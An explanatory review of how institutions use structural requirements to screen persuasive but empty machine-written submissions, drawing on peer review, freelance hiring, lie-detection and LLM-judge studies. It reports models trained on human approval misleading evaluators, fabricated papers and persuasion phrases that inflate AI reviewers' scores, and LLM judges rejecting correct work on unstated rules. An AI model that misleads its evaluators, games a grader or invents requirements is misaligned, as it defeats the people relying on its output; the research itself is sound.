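# Structural requirements as filters against persuasive but empty machine-written submissions

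## What structural requirements are and how to judge a filter

A structural requirement is a rule, fixed in advance, about what a document must contain before an institution will act on it. A court expects a complaint to state the facts supporting the accusation. A grant fund may ask for a budget and a timetable, a journal for a data file, and a software project for the steps that reproduce a bug. Institutions adopted most of these rules before machine writing, to save readers' time and to treat applicants alike. Now that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made fluent text easy to produce, institutions also use the rules to screen out documents that read well but lack substance. Evidence on whether the rules do this better than a careful reader's general impression is scattered across law, research funding, publishing and software.

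Here are two invented applications to a small fund for clean drinking water. The first reads: "Our initiative will harness community partnerships to deliver measurable, lasting improvements in water safety, empowering households across the valley with evidence-based solutions." The second reads: "We want to test 40 wells for arsenic in May. Lab charges £18 each. Two nurses from the clinic take the samples. If a well is over the limit we paint the pump red and tell the owner."

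A tired reader who scores each application out of ten may well rank the first higher, because it uses the vocabulary of a funded project and the second looks like a note. Yet nobody could carry out the first application, or check a year later whether its author had done so. Asking how many wells there are, who takes the samples, what the work costs and what happens after a bad result reverses the ranking, because the first application answers none of these questions.

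The mark out of ten is an overall judgment, a single verdict on the whole text without separate answers to fixed questions. The four questions are structural requirements. The first application is an empty submission, one that reads well but lacks the facts, evidence or workable plan its claims need. The second is sound, provided that the wells, the nurses and the laboratory exist. The first applicant could ask a chatbot for a new version with 42 wells, a price and two named nurses, all invented. That version would answer every question and still be empty. The value of a requirement therefore depends on how hard it is to satisfy with false information, which varies greatly from one requirement to another.

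### Five kinds of requirement

- Format: length, headings, file type, the order of the parts. Example: a two-page limit on a project summary.
- Completeness: an entry in every field. Example: a bug-report form that the reporter cannot send without entering a version number.
- Specificity: who, what, when, how much. Example: a rule that a complaint of fraud must name the speaker, the statement and the date.
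- Evidence: each claim tied to something another person can check. Example: a security report that comes with a script triggering the flaw.
- Commitment: a plan fixed before the result is known. Example: preregistration, in which researchers deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan in a dated record before they collect data.

A language model can easily meet demands for format and completeness, and so can a person who is willing to lie. The software project curl, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, once added a field to its security form in which reporters had to declare any use of AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Every later form was complete, but the field no longer distinguished reporters who had used AI from those who hadn't.

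Specificity is harder to classify. A specific statement is usually a checkable claim, meaning that someone else could find it false with reasonable effort, but it filters nothing until someone checks it. Much scoring of specificity skips that step. The appendix to *More Versus Better*, a 2026 study of submissions to a management journal, describes a typical automatic measure that gives two points for each number in the text and three for a p-value or a sample size, and subtracts one for each vague word such as "some" or "various". An invented sample size earns the same three points as a real one. A check that is satisfied when a statement appears, whether or not it is true, is a presence-based criterion. Evidence and commitment requirements differ because they point to something outside the document, such as a script that runs or fails, or a plan with a date on it. This also makes them more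 work for the reader, since someone has to run the script or compare the finished paper with the plan.

Some defences against machine-written submissions are not structural requirements, because they place no demand on a paper's contents. In 2026 arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), capped individual submissions at two a month (Cutts, 2026, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*). Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, described the decision as sharpening the debate over low-quality AI output. The cap limits how much one person can send, but an author's first paper of the month passes whether it is empty or sound.

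### Machine-written and empty are different properties

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, as Verma reported in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). The problem extends beyond research. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan collected evidence on fifty kinds of communication, including insurance claims, patent applications and letters to elected officials, that the effort of writing used to limit. Sound work can suffer even when nobody misjudges it. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) published a letter from a journal that had rejected a paper unread because it had more submissions than it could review.

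The most detailed record comes from the journal *Organization Science*. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions made between January 2021 and February 2026, and found 42% more in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. The paper calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but that period includes the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the comparison may understate the change. It used Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote, on each abstract and attributed nearly all of the growth to submissions containing AI writing.

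Measured writing quality fell over the same years. The main measure was Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives lower scores to text with long sentences and words of many syllables. By January 2026 the average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021, and the heavier the AI use, the lower the score. This seems at odds with the common assumption that machine text is always polished, partly because the formula measures only how easy prose is to read, and a paragraph can be grammatical, confident and correct in its genre but still hard to read. AI-heavy abstracts also had fewer passives, less hedging and a higher specificity score under the point system described above, so they looked more precise even though they were harder to read. An experiment on "polish" therefore has to specify which of these qualities it varied.

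The journal's editors rejected 69.6% of submissions in the highest AI band (a Pangram score above 70%) without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% in the lowest band (below 15%). They invited revisions of 3.2% of the first group and 11.9% of the second. These figures don't establish that the editors' overall judgment caught empty papers, because nobody knows which of the rejected papers were sound. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same first author, the link between AI score and rejection shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so some of the gap probably reflects who relies on AI rather than what AI does to a paper. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, said in remarks reproduced in *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) that a reader often cannot identify AI slop from the abstract, or even from skimming the full text.

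The same table gives the clearest evidence that being machine-written and being empty are separate properties. Fifteen of the 473 most heavily machine-written submissions received an invitation to revise, and editors desk-rejected 1,204 of the 2,754 least machine-written ones. Papers with light AI use (15% to 30%) did no worse than those with almost none.

Curl is a clearer example, because machine authorship stopped being a good sign of an empty report there within months. The project closed its bug bounty, which paid for reports of security flaws, at the start of February 2026 after a flood of junk. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post by curl's maintainer, says that by April almost every security report showed signs of AI use and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Yet the project was confirming 15% to 16% of them as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before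 AI. A filter that rejected machine-written reports would have removed mostly junk in February, but by April it would have rejected nearly every report of a real flaw. Because the link between authorship and quality can change this quickly, a filter should be judged by how it handles empty and sound submissions, regardless of who or what wrote them.

### Catch rate, sound-pass rate and the trouble with accuracy

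Two numbers describe a filter. The catch rate is the share of empty or flawed submissions that it rejects. The sound-pass rate is the share of sound submissions that it lets through. Institutions tend to care about a third quantity, the make-up of the pile they end up accepting, and that follows from the first two together with the share of bad submissions coming in. Write c for the catch rate, s for the sound-pass rate and b for the share of incoming submissions that are bad. Then:

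share of accepted submissions that are sound = s(1 − b) / [s(1 − b) + (1 − c)b]

The top line counts the sound submissions that get through, and the bottom line adds the bad ones that slip past.

Real rates help show how the formula behaves, and the cleanest ones come from tests of LLM judges, which are large language models that score or review text. The operator gives the judge the document, any source material, and either a bare request for a verdict or a rubric, which is a written set of criteria. A judge given only the bare request is a machine version of overall judgment. Rubrics often consist of yes-or-no questions, or checks. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), for example, models read security reports alongside an inventory of the computer system in question and answered each check in turn. A single "no" failed the report, a scoring rule known as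 all-must-pass.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve language models to review chip designs written in the hardware language Verilog. The test set had 114 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty module written to the same specification, and Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation. A model saw one module at a time and had to call it correct or buggy. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. By catch rate alone, these eleven were all excellent and nearly equal, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct modules.

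The table below calculates what would happen if two of those models kept the same rates on 1,000 submissions, 800 of them bad. It is not a forecast, because the rates come from chip designs and may differ for grant proposals.

| Filter | Catch rate | Sound-pass rate | Accuracy | Sound submissions lost (of 200) | Share of accepted that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0 | 20% |
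| Reject everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 200 | nothing accepted |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 41.2% | 87% | 118 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 98.2% | 97% | 4 | 88% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If 80% of submissions are bad, a filter that rejects everything unread is 80% accurate, so a harsh filter can look skilled. Asgari and colleagues found this problem with a machine-written rubric that failed nearly all correct reports but would still have scored 89% on a test set in which nine reports in ten were flawed. When bad items are rare, accuracy can make a lenient filter look skilled instead. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The second judge was more accurate than the first (90% against 85%), although it missed 36 of the violations and the first missed only 20.

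The last column of the table, the share of accepted submissions that are sound, is also misleading. An institution that looked only at what it had accepted would see almost no difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, at 85% and 88% sound, even though one of them had discarded more than half of the good work. Rejected submissions leave little trace, and their authors may go elsewhere. The share also changes with the mix of submissions, even when the filter stays the same. If the proportion of bad submissions rose from 80% to 95%, the sound share of what Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted would fall from 88% to about 60% at the same error rates.

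Collot and colleagues recommend combining the two rates into one figure, Youden's J, which is the catch rate plus the sound-pass rate minus one. J is 0 for both of the filters that read nothing, 0.39 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and it does not change with the share of bad submissions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses the same quantity, expressed as the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, as its main measure, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every fault but is useless. J is convenient for ranking judges, but the two rates are more informative when reported separately, because J treats the two errors as equally serious and for institutions they seldom are. Hearing a hopeless lawsuit wastes some of a court's time, whereas throwing out a good one may end the plaintiff's only chance of a remedy.

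A model can correctly flag a faulty module without identifying the fault. When Mahmud audited the explanations behind the verdicts, Llama 3.3 70B had flagged 74% of the faulty modules but identified the actual fault in only 41%. Its other correct flags came with wrong or vague reasons, as will happen when a model rejects by habit.

### Better at what, and at what cost

A new structural requirement may catch more empty submissions only because it makes the filter stricter. Readers who use overall judgment can also be stricter, for example by raising the pass mark from six to eight. A fair test therefore sets both methods to pass the same share of sound submissions and compares how many empty ones each catches. If structural requirements catch more under those conditions, they reveal information that overall judgment missed. If their advantage comes only from rejecting more submissions, raising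 the pass mark would have achieved the same result.

How much a filter harms sound submissions also depends on what it requires. Mahmud found that models sometimes justified rejecting correct chip designs by citing rules about timing and coding style that the specification had never stated. Similarly, Asgari and colleagues found that their machine-written checks failed correct security reports for leaving out repair advice that nobody had requested. Such a requirement can make a filter worse at both keeping sound submissions and rejecting empty ones, if sound applicants struggle to meet it and a language model does not. If the water fund had insisted on a stakeholder map and a theory of change, it might well have lost the two nurses and kept the first applicant, whose chatbot can produce both documents in a minute.

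## Why demanding specifics should work, and when it should stop working

A requirement can separate sound submissions from empty ones only if their authors respond to it differently. Economists have offered two reasons why they might. An answer may be harder to produce for someone whose submission has no substance, or readers may take a missing answer as a sign that the submission is weak. Psychologists who study lying have added a third, that liars avoid stating details somebody could check. All three accounts are older than chatbots, and easily generated text weakens some of them more than others.

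### The cost of an answer

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how employers can learn about applicants from a qualification that anyone is free to obtain. The qualification need not teach anything useful, as long as it is easier for able people to earn. Able people then find it worth getting and others don't, so employers can use it to tell them apart. A requirement that is equally tedious for everyone doesn't separate applicants this way, however demanding it is.

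The same reasoning applies to a grant form. Write V for what a place on the shortlist is worth to an applicant, c₁ for what a satisfactory answer costs a sound applicant, and c₂ for what it costs an empty one. The form separates the two when

c₁ < V < c₂

Suppose any applicant would spend up to ten hours to get on the invented water fund's shortlist. Applicants who want to test 40 wells can write down their wells, prices and dates in two hours, because they have already made the plan. Someone without a plan would need fifteen hours to invent a coherent one, and so doesn't apply. The form has screened out that person without anyone at the fund verifying a well. This is very useful to an overworked institution, but it also means that all the fund's information comes from who took the trouble to answer.

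A chatbot cuts the fifteen hours to a few minutes, so both applicants now complete the form. It saves the sound applicant less time, because that applicant still has to get the facts right, while the other can accept any plausible figures. The form may now even take the sound applicant longer than the other, in which case making it longer would drive away sound applicants first.

The best field evidence of this collapse comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine criteria. Five, which counted double, concerned the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the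 details of the posting and understood the task. The other four covered general qualities, including clear English and a professional tone.

Before ChatGPT's release, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on bids that averaged $149. Employers valued the job-specific part of the score, but the value they placed on the general part was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So specifics counted for more than polish in this market, and employers had reason to care about them. Workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, workers took only about a minute and a half from opening the posting to sending the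 proposal.

By the spring of 2024, the value of one standard deviation in the score had fallen to about $15, and the score no longer predicted which hired workers would do the job well. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. The longer a worker spent on an AI-written proposal, the lower it tended to score. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers could not observe that time and could no longer infer it from the text.

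Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of that writing tool on 19 April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million applications to 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. Only freelancers on certain paid plans got the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. They measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between letter and job posting, giving rarer words more weight. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31.

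It is less certain whether this helped individual freelancers. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues estimated that using the tool raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 51%, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. Their November 2026 revision estimates a gain of 44% from using the tool and 5.2% from having access to it. Those estimates are significant at the 5% level, but they assume that freelancers with and without the tool would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and they do not hold under plausible departures from that assumption. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 only five weeks before the tool's launch, which complicates any before-and-after comparison.

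The change in employers' behaviour is much better established. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% (51% in the earlier version), and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before cut their reliance on tailoring by about half, while those hiring there for the first time cut it by a little over a quarter. Even for letters written without the tool, the link with callbacks weakened by 36%. Some of those letters may have come from ChatGPT, but the finding suggests that people who still wrote careful letters themselves got less credit for them. Employers relied more on the site's reputation scores, which summarise past work and reviews, and the link between those scores and callbacks grew by 22%.

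Using different measures of tailoring, both studies found that tailored letters helped applicants much less after the tool arrived than before. But they cover the same website and product launch, so they amount to two analyses of one case. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, in completion rates or in wages. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, and in it employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Both results can be right if the harm lies in who gets the job. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. If so, employers who fell back on reputation scores replaced little of the information they had lost.

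In an interview about *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a paper on pitches, résumés and cover letters, the economist Bo Cowgill argued that AI can make differences in skill clearer under some conditions. This could happen if skilled people benefited more from using it. But weaker writers gained most on Freelancer.com and in the experiment behind *Labor market signals* (2026). In that experiment, the improvement brought no extra interview invitations because it was mostly in standard passages of the cover letter that had little influence on recruiters.

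Tailoring is also unusually easy for a language model, because the job posting contains nearly all the information it needs. The water fund's call for applications, however, does not include the number of contaminated wells in the valley. An applicant who doesn't know that number has to leave it out or make it up, and either choice carries a risk that a generic cover letter does not.

### Silence as bad news

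Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and the economist Sanford Grossman, in the same year, analysed what happens when people can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. For example, applicants to the water fund might hold signed permissions from anywhere between none and 40 well owners, with every number equally common, and be free to attach the letters or leave them out. A reader who sees no letters first assumes the applicant has the average number, 20, so everyone with more than 20 gains by attaching theirs. The remaining applicants now average about 10, so those with more than 10 attach theirs too, and this continues until only applicants with no permissions attach nothing. Economists call this unravelling. It implies that a sceptical reader can treat silence as the worst case and will usually be right.

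In its pure form, the argument needs no required field, because applicants volunteer their good news. But the reader has to notice when an applicant leaves something out, and has to believe that the applicant could have supplied it. Later theoretical work showed that disclosure becomes incomplete when readers cannot tell whether a person has the information. A required field helps with both conditions, because an omission leaves a visible blank and applicants can't say that nobody asked. In free text, an applicant can write "community partnerships" where the number of wells should be, and a tired reader may not notice that the number is missing. This is a good theoretical reason to expect fixed questions to outperform an overall impression, and it doesn't depend on how much work the form takes to complete.

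The theory depends on applicants being unable to lie. If an applicant can invent 42 permissions without effort or risk, nobody who wants the money will leave the field blank, and the reader learns nothing from a completed one. People could always lie on forms, but a consistent, detailed lie used to take effort, and that effort partly served the purpose that proof serves in the theory. Without it, a specific statement counts as disclosure only if something beyond the author's control supports it, such as a laboratory that confirms its quotation or a well owner who answers the telephone.

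### Details that somebody could check

In *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) describe a dilemma for liars. A detailed story is more believable, but details give an investigator something to check. One way out is to supply plenty of details that nobody can check. In 2014, the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher built a lie detection method on this idea, called the verifiability approach. Coders count the details in a statement that an investigator could in principle confirm: things the person did with, or in front of, someone identifiable, things a camera recorded, and things that left a trace such as a receipt or a phone call. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen at the time of a burglary. If she had said she was on the number 25 bus, the police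 would have had something to check.

In one of the 2014 experiments, some participants stole an exam paper on a university campus while others went about their normal business for half an hour. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual. Among those told beforehand that the interviewer would look for checkable details, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 such details and liars gave 7.0, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations, which is very large for a single cue.

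In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated this part of the experiment in Amsterdam with 72 people and a preregistered plan. They noted that at least one of the method's three inventors had co-authored each of the 13 earlier reports found by a recent review. Truth tellers again gave more checkable details than liars, 7.2 against 3.8, but the effect had shrunk to 0.50 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen truth teller outscores a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Amsterdam participants had only 15 minutes on campus to account for, which may explain part of the drop.

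Two meta-analyses found typical effects close to the Amsterdam figure. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 people and found a difference of 0.42. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found a difference of 0.49. Neither analysis confirmed the other half of the theory, that liars pad their stories with uncheckable details. Vrij and colleagues report that the effect rises to 0.80 when interviewers explicitly ask people to include details that an investigator can check. This is encouraging because that request closely resembles a structural requirement. However, the larger meta-analysis found a smaller effect when participants had an incentive to appear credible, as anyone applying for money does.

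*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) helps explain why asking for specifics makes such a difference. The researchers asked 410 people to write to a doctor for a sick-leave certificate. Half had had COVID-19 and half had to pretend. A warning that someone might check the details raised the number of checkable details in honest letters from 4.7 to 11.0, while the number in faked letters stayed at about 2.3. The fakers also wrote more after the warning, but they added only uncheckable details. The warning therefore worked by drawing out facts that honest people had not thought to mention. An institution that never asks for specifics may be rejecting sound submissions from people who could easily have supplied them.

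The fakers in this experiment got no reward for being believed, and nobody verified anything. Ribatti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which warned fakers did invent checkable details, and wrote longer statements than the honest participants. Whether people believe the threat of checking may also matter. Only 46% of the Amsterdam participants thought anyone was likely to check what they had written.

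Another Amsterdam result is a problem for filtering machine text by counting specifics. The total number of details, checkable or not, separated truth tellers from liars better than the number of checkable details did (0.80 against 0.50), and Verschuere and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the original data. Much of the method's success may therefore come from liars saying less, whereas a language model will generate as much detail as anyone requests.

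These experiments measured restraint in people who weigh the risk of each detail they give. An applicant who asks a chatbot for a detailed plan doesn't weigh that risk, and may not even read the names and prices that come back. Counting checkable details should therefore stop working as a test of honesty. Checking them might work better than before, because a text full of careless inventions contains far more false details to find than a cautious liar's statement would. This is a prediction, since the liars in these experiments composed their own statements. It is consistent with studies in which interviewers already held evidence and could compare a suspect's story with it. Across eight such studies, Vrij and colleagues report, truth tellers and liars differed by 1.06 standard deviations in how well their statements matched the evidence. They caution that researchers designed those experiments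 around the evidence, which may make the technique look more effective than it is.

### The price of a false specific

Whether an applicant gains by inventing facts depends on four quantities. Let V again be the value of getting through, p the chance that a check exposes the invention, L the loss that exposure brings beyond the rejection itself, and k the cost of writing the thing. Invention pays when

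(1 − p)V − pL > k

When writing was slow, k deterred many people even at institutions that never checked anything. With k close to zero, only p and L are left, and the condition for deterrence becomes

p > V / (V + L)

If an author would lose as much from exposure as they would gain from success, the institution has to catch more than half of the invented specifics to deter them. If the loss would be nine times the gain, catching a little over one in ten is enough. But if exposure means only a rejection, the author loses nothing, and only a perfect check deters anybody. The author can also send the same application to a hundred funds. If each fund catches 80% of such applications, about 20 still get through.

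Many institutions have little control over L. The water fund could ban an applicant it had caught, but that person might reapply under another name. Severe penalties also discourage honest applicants from being specific. An applicant might promise in good faith to test 40 wells, then find that two have dried up. If the fund punishes that false number as fraud, careful applicants will learn to write "several wells".

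Demanding more specifics raises p, provided someone checks them all. Suppose each invented detail has a one-in-three chance of exposure, independently of the others. Checking one detail then catches a third of the fabricators, and checking four catches about 80%. A consistent set of inventions would escape detection more often, since details that support one another tend to be exposed or missed together.

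### A filter before and after cheap text

The following numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate how these effects combine. A fund receives 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are sound. It adds a required field that 90% of sound applicants fill in well, but only 20% of empty ones do. After chatbots arrive, three times as many empty applicants apply, and they fill in the field as well as sound applicants do. The fund then checks the answers and exposes 80% of the invented ones. In the last row, the prospect of exposure also deters half of the empty applicants.

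| Situation | Sound received | Empty received | Sound passing | Empty passing | Share of passing that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap text | 200 | 800 | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Empty submissions triple, but fill the field no better | 200 | 2,400 | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Empty submissions fill the field 90% of the time, but do not multiply | 200 | 800 | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Both changes together | 200 | 2,400 | 180 | 2,160 | 8% |
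| Both changes, with a check | 200 | 2,400 | 180 | 432 | 29% |
| Both changes, with a check and deterrence | 200 | 1,200 | 180 | 216 | 45% |

Either change alone does serious damage, but tripling the empty submissions doesn't make the filter any worse at separating them from sound ones. The filter becomes useless once empty submissions fill in the field as often as sound ones. In the fourth row, 8% of the passing submissions are sound, the same share as among all 2,600 received, so the fund would have done equally well by discarding a tenth of all submissions at random.

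With the check in place, the filter rejects 82% of empty submissions, up from the 80% that the field alone used to reject, and still passes 90% of the sound ones. Yet only 29% of accepted submissions are sound, down from 53%, because so many more empty ones arrive. To get back to 53% by checking alone, the fund would have to expose about 93% of the inventions. If the check wrongly rejected one in ten of the sound submissions that reached it, the fund would lose 18 good projects and the sound share would fall from 29% to 27%.

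Somebody also has to check the submissions. In the fifth row, 2,340 reach that stage, of which one in 13 is sound, and checking them all at 15 minutes each would take 585 hours. The original field took the fund almost no effort to operate, because the applicants did the work. The value of demanding specifics now depends largely on how easily a reader can test the answer, and a script that either triggers a software flaw or doesn't is far easier to test than a claim about 42 wells in a distant valley.

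## Experiments on how polish sways overall judgment

At most institutions, the alternative to requiring specifics is a reader's overall judgment, which is easy to improve on. In experiments, both people and language models have given good marks to work without substance, and language models have changed their marks when only the wording changed. Some kinds of polish affect scores much more than others. In the most thorough test so far, elaborate vocabulary had almost no effect on AI reviewers' scores, while a confident account of the evidence had a considerable effect.

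### Human readers

In the classic demonstration, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory in medical education as an expert called Myron Fox. They coached him to combine warmth and humour with double talk, invented words and contradictions. Most of the 55 educators and health professionals who saw the lecture, live or on film, rated it favourably. In 2014, Peer and Babad showed the original film to new groups of students, who also rated it well. When asked directly about learning, however, these students reported that they had enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned from it, which their favourable ratings had not shown.

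Markers can also miss machine authorship. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students at a British university. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and gave them better grades on average than real students received. But many of the answers may have been good, so the result does not show that the markers rewarded empty writing.

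In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

Expert reviewers have more time, but their verdicts are inconsistent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices,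 so the real committees did share some standards. Inconsistency is different from being swayed by polish, but it limits how well overall judgment can work as a filter, even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

Human reviewers' scores still predict conference decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared the two on 8,015 submissions to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate, because the people making the decisions could see those scores.

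### Papers with nothing behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on papers known to be empty. GPT-5 wrote machine learning papers without running any experiments, inventing the data, graphs and results. The researchers told it to make each paper convincing in one of five ways, or in all five. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged the models' overall scores.

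They set two pass marks using 200 real ICLR submissions. The stricter one, 7 out of 10, brought the reviewers' acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's own rate of 32%. The looser one, 6.67, was the score from which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human committee.

| What GPT-5 did to make the paper convincing | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
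|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added precise statistics and error bars | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the wording and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Included a proof with a hidden flaw | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even at the stricter cutoff, the reviewers accepted the invented papers at least as often as the conference accepted real ones. The widely quoted 82% acceptance rate is the highest result, from one strategy at the looser cutoff. Invented statistics did better than polished wording and drew almost the same number of complaints, which supports the earlier point that unchecked specifics are easy to fake. However, the experiment didn't include a plain version of the invented papers, so it can show how the five strategies compare with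 one another but not how much any of them added.

The reviewers saw only the paper, and without the data they may have had no way to distinguish a careful invention from a real result. But they also passed some papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. Depending on the strategy, o3 flagged 26% to 51% of the papers, then gave between a quarter and a half of those an acceptance-level score. For o4-mini, the share of flagged papers that received such a score reached 100% under three strategies, but these figures are based on only a handful of papers.

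In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six automated research systems specifications based on eight award-winning machine learning papers and obtained 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. An automated review process from a conference for AI scientists accepted ten of the remaining 37. Three experienced researchers then read each of those ten, and their average score for each system's papers fell between reject and borderline reject.

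Fifty-nine per cent of the human evaluations reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to the automated reviews, but the body attributes it to the human ones, as does *RECLAIM* (2026), a later test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results. Gaddipati and colleagues told the human reviewers that machines had written the papers, to discourage charitable readings, so some of the difference between human and automated verdicts may come from that warning.

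Even with the warning, the human reviewers probably missed a lot. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, only writes text, so any experimental results in its papers did not come from real experiments. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate for any system, and rated those papers slightly above the rest. The numbers are tiny, and Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the experiments behind any of the manuscripts. Still, the result suggests that experts reading only the text can also overlook missing work.

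The choice of AI reviewer can affect a paper's rating as much as the paper itself does. *RECLAIM* cites earlier work in which models compared papers by a system called AI-Researcher with the human originals. The share judged comparable ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them. It also cites a case in which language models gave machine-generated papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

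### Persuasive phrases in wrong answers

Mathematics gives a cleaner test because appeals to the marker don't affect whether a solution is right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to up to 100 problems from each of six sets of test questions. They then added sentences using one of seven persuasion techniques, such as flattering the marker, mentioning how hard the work had been, or claiming that an expert had approved the solution or that the marker had supported similar reasoning before. Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the added sentences.

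Most of the increases were small. In the full results for four of the judges, the largest was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 after an appeal to its supposed past judgments. Combining two techniques raised another judge's score by up to 10.6%. Appeals to pity usually failed.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but the models differed greatly. GPT-4o gave the persuasive version a lower score than the plain one in 28 of 42 comparisons. It reacted worst to the claim that most people agreed with the solution, which lowered its average score on all six sets of problems. All 14 judges are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's best models.

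The scores given without any persuasion may be more worrying. On every set of problems, all four judges gave wrong solutions more than half marks on average, and GPT-3.5 gave them about four out of five. Some of this may be reasonable partial credit for solutions with only one error, but these judges would still be a problem for an institution that needs to reject wrong answers.

### The same research in different words

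Asking a chatbot to improve a paper is ordinary and usually permitted. Baumann and colleagues tested how this affects the scores AI reviewers give, using 60 ICLR submissions. They gave a language model each paper's source text and an AI review of it, asked for a rewrite without any new experiments, and sent the result back to an AI reviewer. They repeated this with four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewers. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper.

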